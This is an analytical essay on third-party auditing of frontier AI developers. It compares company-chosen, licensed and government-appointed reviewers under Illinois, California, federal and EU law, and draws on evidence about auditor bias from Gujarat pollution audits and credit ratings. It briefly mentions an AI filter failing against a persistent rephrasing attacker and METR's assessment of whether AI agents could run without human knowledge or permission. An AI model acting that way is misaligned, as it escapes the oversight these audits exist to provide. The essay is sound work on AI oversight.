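This design is quick to enact. Illinois senators announced SB 315 as an AI bill on 13 May 2026, and it had cleared both houses by 29 May. State examiners would have required a budget, salaries and a recruitment plan. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, told CBS News that lawmakers kept the audits in the bill because they had found that large accounting firms and a growing number of specialist firms could do them.

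The company also knows which parts of its work need a biologist and which need a security engineer, and it can pay rates that a state agency could not. In Illinois, developers pay for the audits and for the state's administration of the Act. A legislature can therefore require a lot of skilled work at little expense to taxpayers.

Mandatory audits create demand for auditors before anyone has agreed on standards for them. Malackowski and Malackowski compare this with the early days of electricity, when Underwriters Laboratories began testing products that manufacturers insisted were safe. Their example supports independent testing more than it supports letting companies choose their auditors, because an insurance investigator founded the laboratory. Insurers lose money when a dangerous product passes a test, while its manufacturer may want it to pass.

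### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Auditor shopping means choosing or changing an auditor to get a more favourable conclusion. It can happen without a bribe or a dishonest auditor. Finch may sincerely believe that a four-day delay is trivial. If several companies prefer Finch for that reason, Finch will grow and Marlow will lose work, until Marlow's partners start to reconsider how seriously to treat late signatures. Studies in other industries have found that auditors are more lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

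The small pool of qualified firms limits how far a company can shop for an auditor, but the company can keep shopping after an audit has begun. In Illinois, the duty to publish starts when the company receives the auditor's report. If an auditor warned the company of a bad finding before delivering its report, the company could pay the auditor in full, end the contract, hire another firm and publish only the second firm's report. Nothing in the Illinois Act's audit provisions expressly forbids this. The company might be making a misleading statement about its compliance, which the Act does prohibit, but the Attorney General would have to find out about the first audit before acting.

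Under American securities law, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must report the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation. Illinois could adopt the same rule for AI audits. It could also require the audit to cover every release in the preceding twelve months and require a dismissed auditor to send its draft findings to the Attorney General.

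Publishing audit reports will help too, because readers can eventually compare how often each auditor reports a material deviation. An auditor that never reports one may have careful clients, so readers would also need to see how different auditors treated similar facts, which they can't do if companies redact those facts. Even if no rule requires it, a company can show that it did not shop for a lenient auditor by appointing one several years in advance and publishing the agreed test for a material deviation before the work starts.

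## Reviewers licensed or appointed by a public authority

Larkfield could hire the lenient firm Finch because nobody else had a say. A public authority can limit that choice by deciding which firms may compete for the work, or it can choose the reviewer itself. Licensing of AI reviewers has not yet begun in the United States. California passed two laws in September 2026, but their main provisions don't take effect for years, and a federal bill went to committee in July. Public authorities have been appointing reviewers for longer, mostly outside AI.

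### California's voluntary licence

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI companies against safety criteria. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a status of that name. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation and describes the scheme as voluntary.

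The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, with enough documentation for the agency to check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses. If the applicant qualifies, the agency designates it as an IVO. The law sets no date for the first designation.

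No company has to hire an IVO. Larkfield could choose any designated organisation, an auditor without the designation, or no one at all, so in practice the designation is a quality mark.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods and any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It doesn't have to report what it found at any company, so the agency might not learn that an IVO had never failed a client.

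The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider poor adherence to standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. None of these failings automatically ends an IVO's designation.

A company's main legal reason to hire an IVO would be protection in court, and legislators weakened that protection as the bill progressed. In an early version, certification was a defence against liability for harm. Under a later version, the developer of a certified model was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to rebut this. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The change probably reduces demand for IVOs, but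 it also gives careless companies less reason to seek a lenient one, because certification would protect them less from lawsuits.

Legislators also dropped a plan for the Attorney General to designate these bodies for three years at a time, and another to create a state commission on AI safety. A late version of the bill barred an IVO from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final version omits the word "financial" and lets the IVO accept market-rate payment if the fee doesn't depend on the result. An IVO that earned half its income from Larkfield could still qualify, unless the agency decided that the money was affecting the IVO's judgement.

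The scope of a covered audit also shrank. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which the audit could assess a model against "an advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Summaries of SB 813 are unreliable because so many versions are in circulation. For example, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) prints the enacted text below a summary that still describes the abandoned commission. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, proposed the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

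### What the auditor registry adds

California's AB 1405, signed the same day, is closer to a compulsory licence in that nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering from 1 January 2029. Its definition of a covered audit matches SB 813's. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of the controls that Larkfield uses to comply with its framework would probably count as a covered audit.

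To register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words and the procedure it follows. It doesn't have to pass an examination or prove that it understands frontier models. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The law regulates auditors more closely after they register. They must assign people with the necessary skills, stay independent of the client and refuse to evaluate their own work. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence and state whether the client followed its internal safety standards, if the audit covers them. The reports go to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

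The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor a chance to contest the removal or correct the violation.

The law treats licensed accountants differently. It deems them to satisfy its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Unlike the agency, the Board has experience of disciplining auditors, but it has no experience of deciding whether an accountant misjudged a virology test.

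Running the programme could cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an agency estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, but even $10 million would be small next to the revenue of the audited companies.

### A compulsory licence in the FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers to use licensed reviewers. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

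The bill treats compliance and adequacy separately. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would need an annual compliance audit, in terms close to those of the Illinois law. The auditor would not need a licence, so a firm like Finch could do this work. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, which leaves more room for judgement than checking compliance.

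A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan for testing adequacy, prescribing corrections and keeping its methods up to date, along with the qualifications of its staff and the names of any subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on each decision.

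The company would then choose and retain a licensed IVO. It would have a year to do so from the day the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with capacity for a client. If only one or two IVOs had qualified by then, companies would have little choice, so the IVOs would have little reason to please them.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. This improves on Illinois, where the company gets the report first. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

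The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding. The bill allows such an order to go to "a licensed IVO", and this wording may give the Under Secretary a limited power to appoint a second organisation to repeat the first one's work.

### What would cost an IVO its licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on certain findings, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the company failed to make.

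This last rule gives the IVO a strong reason to look for faults. Suppose Marlow and Finch are both licensed, and Larkfield's filter stops 99 per cent of single requests but fails against a user who keeps rephrasing. If Marlow reports this weakness, Finch does not, and it later becomes public, Finch loses its licence and Marlow keeps its own. The rule could also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable fault, including many that hardly matter.

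It would be hard to apply, though, because the bill's standard leaves so much to the IVO's judgment. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two IVOs agree that Larkfield's model will bring $8 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. One puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $0.5 billion, and approves the model. The other puts it at 1 in 50, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and refuses approval. Nobody can measure such a small probability precisely, so the Under Secretary might struggle to show that the lenient IVO was wrong until the model had caused serious harm.

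Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO could face. The bill bars IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply to developers. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it reduces the risk of being sued, which helps keep auditors careful in other fields.

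The bill's verification rules don't stop a company from replacing a strict IVO after its first report. The Under Secretary would already have that report, but other IVOs would notice that a strict one had lost the contract. Congress's audit office would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence, so legislators might notice if companies kept replacing strict IVOs.

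### Where the federal bill stands

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to reach the committee's drafting stage in September with new language on containing AI systems. There is no sign that it has become law.

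Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when its term ends in early January 2027, though the sponsors could reintroduce it, perhaps in a different form. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that voters seem to want action on AI but that the form it will take is not yet clear.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the bill, from June, in which the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have licensed the IVOs. The IVOs would have checked legal compliance as well as adequacy. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, his co-sponsor Scott Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the initial draft.

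### The European Commission's power to appoint experts

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not the company agrees. The Commission's AI Office can do this if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

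The Commission may use its own staff for the evaluation or appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses can face the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules for these models. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

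The appointed experts must meet the criteria for the scientific panel. They must have expertise in AI, be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the company under review. A consultant who earned fees from OpenAI would therefore have trouble qualifying to evaluate a model from Mistral. Panel members must also publish a declaration of their interests.

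Many of the best evaluators have worked for at least one AI company, so applying such a broad test strictly would leave the Commission with a much smaller group to choose from than the companies have. If the Commission applied it loosely, it would need to explain which ties it accepted and why.

The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation by appointed experts. Its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, and it could start an evaluation without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none has started. Even an unused power can affect a company's behaviour, because a company that expects experts to repeat its tests has less to gain from a flattering result. This depends on companies believing the Commission has people ready to do the work.

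### Government institutes that need an invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States resemble appointed reviewers in that their staff are paid with public money and no company can choose who works there. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model before its release, and the American institute has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested a new model from each company.

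The company therefore keeps the most important power, deciding whether the review happens. If Larkfield invited AISI to test its filter, AISI would choose the staff and the methods, but Larkfield could withhold its most worrying model or deliver it three days before release. An institute that wants to see the next model also has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a private evaluator. The pressure is probably weaker, though, because its staff don't depend on Larkfield for their salaries.

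The developer's consent matters less when anyone can download the model. CAISI ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers, which it couldn't have done with a closed model, and published its evaluation in September 2025. But testing a downloaded model gives no access to the company's records, so it cannot show whether the company followed its safety framework.

### How British financial regulators use skilled persons

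British financial regulators have long used a system in which they either approve or appoint the reviewer. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a report on a bank, insurer or other regulated business from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, consulting or law firm.

The regulator decides what it wants to know, for example whether a bank's checks against money laundering work. It can then order the bank to commission a report. The bank normally proposes a firm from a panel that the regulator has vetted, and the regulator approves or rejects the firm after considering its skills and existing ties to the bank. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to appoint the firm and sign the contract itself, though this is less common. The bank pays in both cases.

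Even when the bank signs the contract, it has less control over the work than an ordinary client would. The contract must allow the skilled person to speak to the regulator and hand over drafts and working papers, and it must waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. Under such a system, Larkfield couldn't pay off a critical auditor before the regulator heard about the problem.

The FCA usually commissions several dozen of these reviews a year, and each can cost from tens of thousands of pounds to several million. A regulator without a large staff could therefore run a similar system for the few companies that build frontier models, provided it had enough experts to write the questions and understand the answers.

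Skilled-person reviews can be slow, and the FCA may not publish them in full. In 2014 it commissioned one into how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and the skilled person delivered the final report in 2016. The FCA published only a summary. The full text leaked to the press before a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018. A two-year review may be acceptable for judging a bank's past conduct, but it would be too slow for deciding whether to release an AI model next month.

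### Solicited, licensed and appointed review compared

| | Solicited | Licensed | Appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The company | The company, from an approved pool | The authority |
| Can the company avoid a review? | Yes, unless a law requires one | Under SB 813, yes; under the FRONTIER bill, a very large developer could not | Not lawfully, once the authority orders one |
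| Can it replace a strict reviewer? | Yes | Usually, with another from the pool | No |
| Who checks competence | The company | The authority, before granting the licence | The authority, for each appointment |
| What a careless reviewer may lose | Reputation | Reputation and the licence | Reputation and future appointments |
| Main weakness | The company can pick a lenient reviewer | Reviewers still compete for the company's business | Quality depends on the authority |
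| Example | METR at Anthropic | An IVO under the FRONTIER bill | Experts under Article 92 |

AISI and CAISI fall between two columns because the authority chooses the reviewers but the company can usually avoid the review. Skilled persons also fall between two columns when a bank proposes them and the regulator approves them, although in that case the regulator decides whether a review takes place.

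### The argument for appointment

The argument begins with the fact that competent reviewers, like Marlow and Finch, can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Defenders of company choice can reply that better standards would remove the disagreement, which is true of some questions, such as whether the head of safety signed before the release. But no standard yet settles how persistent an attacker Larkfield's filter must withstand, and the FRONTIER bill's test requires reviewers to guess at small probabilities.

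Reviewers who want more work from a company tend to give it the benefit of the doubt. Supporters of licensing accept this but argue that the fear of losing a licence discourages leniency. It can do so if the authority finds out about lenient work and is willing to act. But a regulator may hesitate to revoke a licence when few firms hold one, whereas a regulator that appoints reviewers can give the next job to someone else.

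Appointment is meant to reduce a company's leverage over its reviewer by removing its power to choose and dismiss them, but the company can still influence the reviewer in other ways. The appointed firm may sell consulting services to Larkfield, and its staff may hope to work there. The regulator can also be captured, meaning it gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees, because its officials depend on companies for information and may want jobs with them. Capture could do more damage when the regulator appoints reviewers than when companies choose them, because a captured regulator would choose every company's reviewer. Assigning reviewers at random from a vetted list would reduce this danger, since neither Larkfield nor a sympathetic official could choose the reviewer.

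A government with too few experts to carry out reviews itself can appoint private specialists, but it still needs a few people who can judge which specialists are good. AISI's hacking evaluations, which OpenAI cites in its guidance, suggest that a government can recruit such people.

Supporters of licensing have a better argument that several licensed firms with different methods would be less likely to make the same mistake. Fathom wants a competitive market of verifiers, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, values the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists. If one authority chose every reviewer, it might favour a single method, and all the reviews would then miss the same problems. The authority could avoid much of this risk by appointing different firms to different companies and rotating them.

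Political direction is harder to guard against. A government could appoint a lenient reviewer for a national champion it wants to succeed, or a hostile one for a company it has quarrelled with. Priorities can change with an election or a new minister. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 as their governments shifted emphasis. Licensing offers only partial protection, since a minister can also influence who gets a licence. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. Fixed terms, published reasons for each appointment and a right to challenge a biased reviewer in court would help.

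Some critics think appointing reviewers would be too slow. The Royal Bank of Scotland review supports them, but licensing is no quicker to set up. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 January 2027, the rules would have been due by the end of June. If the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO six months after that, companies would have had until the end of 2028 to retain one, and the first reports might not have arrived until mid-2029. Once a system exists, an authority can avoid most of the delay by appointing reviewers in advance for several years, so that they already know the company when it has a model to release.

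Secrets may leak whenever outsiders have access. Appointment adds to the risk because a regulator that collects reports on every frontier company becomes an attractive target for spies, and because companies can't exclude a reviewer whose security practices worry them. The best remedy is to keep sensitive material on the company's premises and send the regulator only the conclusions and the evidence it needs to check them. Companies could also be allowed to object to an appointee on security grounds, and the authority would decide whether the objection is genuine.

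These objections are good reasons not to give an authority sole control over every review, but they don't justify leaving the choice to the company. A compromise based on the skilled-person system could work. For its routine annual review, Larkfield could propose three qualified firms, and the regulator could approve one or reject them all. The regulator would appoint the reviewer itself after a serious incident, if Larkfield dismissed a reviewer early, or if two earlier reviews disagreed about whether a model was safe to release. Larkfield has the most to gain from a friendly reviewer in those cases, and they would be rare enough for a small regulator to handle.

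## Who pays the auditor, and what the evidence says about bias

Even when a regulator appoints Larkfield's reviewer, somebody still has to pay for the work. The fee itself often matters less than the prospect of being hired again. An auditor on a flat fee earns the same amount this year whatever she finds, but her findings can affect whether Larkfield rehires her.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors filed far fewer false reports under a package of reforms that stopped the factories from choosing and paying them. Studies of credit rating agencies suggest a similar effect. There is little direct evidence from AI, and the most useful piece comes from an evaluator that took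 no fee.

### How a report softens without fraud

Suppose Larkfield's auditor finds that the filter stopped 97 of 100 dangerous requests, when Larkfield had promised 99 in its framework. She can write that the filter "missed its target" or that it "performed close to target". She can count two disputed runs as failures or set them aside as technical faults. She can mention the late signature in the summary or on page 40. Each choice is defensible, and every sentence in the report can be true. But if she settles ten such questions in Larkfield's favour, readers will be more reassured than they should be.

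An auditor may favor a client without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Worry about future income can add to the pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described that worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?"

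### When a soft report pays

An auditor who weighed the matter coldly would compare what she gains by softening a report with what she risks. A soft report pays if:

(gain in renewal probability × value of future work) > (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose, for illustration, that Larkfield has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the contract after a soft report and a 50 per cent chance after a candid one, and that the future work is worth $2 million to the auditor. Softening the report then raises her expected income by 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $16 million for softening to lose her money on average; if the chance is 40 per cent, it must exceed $2 million.

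The penalty includes everything she would lose, such as fines, her licence and work from other clients. Few small evaluation firms have $16 million to lose. If a firm can lose at most $3 million, the chance of detection has to exceed about 27 per cent to deter it, and a larger fine would make no difference because the firm couldn't pay it. For the kind of softening described above, the chance of detection may be lower than even 5 per cent, since an investigator reading the report would find no false statement.

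The model does not account for conscience, and many auditors would write a candid report even if it lost them money. It is still useful for comparing reforms. Having an outside party assign auditors removes the gain from pleasing the client, and rechecking auditors' work raises the chance of detecting a biased report. Capping the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client reduces the value of the future work at stake.

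### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat already had a form of licensing, in which the state's pollution board certified private auditors. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the board. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured the pollutants in the plant's air and water.

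The board had strict rules for auditors. It recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the board did little with the reports because it didn't believe them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements.

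The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
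- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

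Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19 per cent of the back-check readings, fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

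The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some misreporting continued. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of those in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new rules worked only by attracting more honest firms.

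About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

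The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

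### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have failed without the others.

If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors would have had the same reason to please the plants. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they couldn't have afforded to measure the pollution. With higher pay but no back-checks, they could have kept the extra money and invented the readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, they would still have wanted to be known as lenient, because that reputation would have brought in clients.

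Two comparisons give weak evidence about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and back-checks. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently been back-checked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the differences. Anyone who cites Gujarat in favour of a pooled fund for AI audits should therefore also cite it in favour of outside assignment and rechecking.

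### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The experiment suggests that licensing won't keep auditors honest if their work is rarely inspected. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates and could serve one plant only for a limited time, but still filed false reports on a large scale. California's SB 813 also lets a state agency withdraw an auditor's status, but that threat will have little effect unless the agency rechecks some of the audits.

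It would be a mistake to expect an 80 per cent improvement in AI auditing, though, because many Gujarat auditors apparently made up their readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. Bias in an AI audit is more likely to affect emphasis and interpretation, which are harder to recheck. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. Similarly, a second evaluator can rerun Larkfield's virology test on the same saved copy of the model, with the same harness. But nobody can check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" by repeating a measurement.

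Rechecking the measurable parts would still make an auditor more careful. Suppose the auditor has skewed the results of five tests, and a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of all the tests. The chance that at least one of those five gets repeated is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The auditor doesn't know which tests will be repeated, so skewing any result risks detection.

Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of auditors. In the study's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, whereas Larkfield might find three candidates for its virology test. An AI auditor also needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is costly, and these longer assignments would suit AI companies.

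The result on pollution depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. An accurate report on Larkfield might embarrass the company, but it would probably change less if no customer, insurer or official acted on it.

### Credit ratings and financial audits

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to default, and in many cases the borrower pays for the rating. Rating a borrower is more like reviewing an AI than measuring pollution is, because the agency has to judge an unlikely future event. In one of two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

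Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may also have used different methods, but it isn't obvious why the effect of that would grow with the business at stake, so the study is fairly good evidence that payment influenced the ratings.

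The findings from inside the single agency suggest that an auditor should separate the people who sign a conclusion from those who sell the work. A firm the size of Accenture could do that, but an evaluator with 15 staff would struggle. The comparison of the two agencies is harder to apply because AI has no established equivalent of investors who pay for ratings, although insurers and large customers come closest.

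Financial auditing has a long history of failures, but remedies have rarely been tested. Koivula and Tlaie write in Tech Policy Press that empirical work has found auditors are systematically biased towards management. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put American auditors of listed companies under a body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

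Under the Act, clients still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in their 2013 study that they knew of no enacted reform in any field that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Finance therefore provides much better evidence that the problem exists than that paying auditors differently would solve it.

Paying up front is a smaller reform that would be easy to copy. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required the rating agencies to charge for their ratings in advance. If Larkfield paid its auditor before she wrote the report, it couldn't withhold the fee over a bad result, though she might still want next year's contract.

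### When reputation restrains bias

An auditor known for accuracy can sometimes charge more, because clients value a clean report from that auditor more highly. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat. They also note that even when clients hire the auditors, a market with only a few audit firms gives them stronger incentives to do good work, because each firm has a valuable reputation to protect. But they add that, in recent American history, even very concentrated markets did not ensure reliable reporting without regulatory oversight.

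A few organisations do most AI evaluation, and the best known would suffer badly if the public caught them hiding a danger. However, reputation restrains bias only when errors come to light. A default exposes an overly generous credit rating. But if an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50, several years may well pass without anything revealing the mistake.

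An evaluator also has a reputation among the companies it tests, which decide whether it gets access to the next model. These companies value an evaluator that is easy to work with, even if the public may prefer bluntness.

### What an unpaid evaluator gave up

METR is unusually open about this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR took no payment, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR writes that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

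Any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary good practice. The right to withdraw silently is more troubling, because a company could have withdrawn after seeing bad results without readers knowing it had ever taken part. METR had no fee to lose, so the "future work" in the model above can include future access as well as income. Paying reviewers from another source does not address their concern about losing that access.

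### Other ways to pay

| Source of money | Main advantage | What the reviewer comes to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The company under review | Available now | The client's goodwill |
| Philanthropy | No fee from the company | Donors' priorities |
| Pooled industry fund | No single company pays the reviewer | The fund's managers and the companies' willingness to keep paying |
| Levy | Companies can't opt out | Whoever sets and spends the levy, and the size of the industry |
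| Insurers | They lose money if the reviewer misses a danger they cover | What the policy covers |
| Government | Public accountability | Budgets and ministers |

Direct payment by the company is the quickest way to get work done, and Anthropic gave urgency as its reason for paying Accenture's Faculty. CNBC also reports that Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government money, but that preference doesn't make Faculty less dependent on the company until such a fund exists.

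Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up approving them without proper scrutiny, which Brundage and colleagues say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Investor funding only postpones this problem. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its investors will presumably want it to find paying customers, which could include AI companies.

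METR is funded mainly by donors, including foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, less than a fifth of the commitments it raised in six months of 2026.

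METR could publish what the free tokens it gets from AI companies would have cost, which would make its dependence on these tokens easier to judge. With its present income, it might be able to buy many of them itself.

Donors can also bias an evaluator, possibly in the opposite direction from a client. Donors who fund research on catastrophic risk may lose interest in an organisation that keeps finding little risk. There is no sign that this has distorted METR's work, and in November it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But an evaluator with a few large donors would be wise to publish its methods before it sees the results.

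An organisation can depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, records in *Funders* a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Philanthropy also fills gaps in public budgets. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI for tests it was developing for the EU AI Office's consortium on manipulation. If a donor stops funding such work, a regulator could be left without tests it was counting on.

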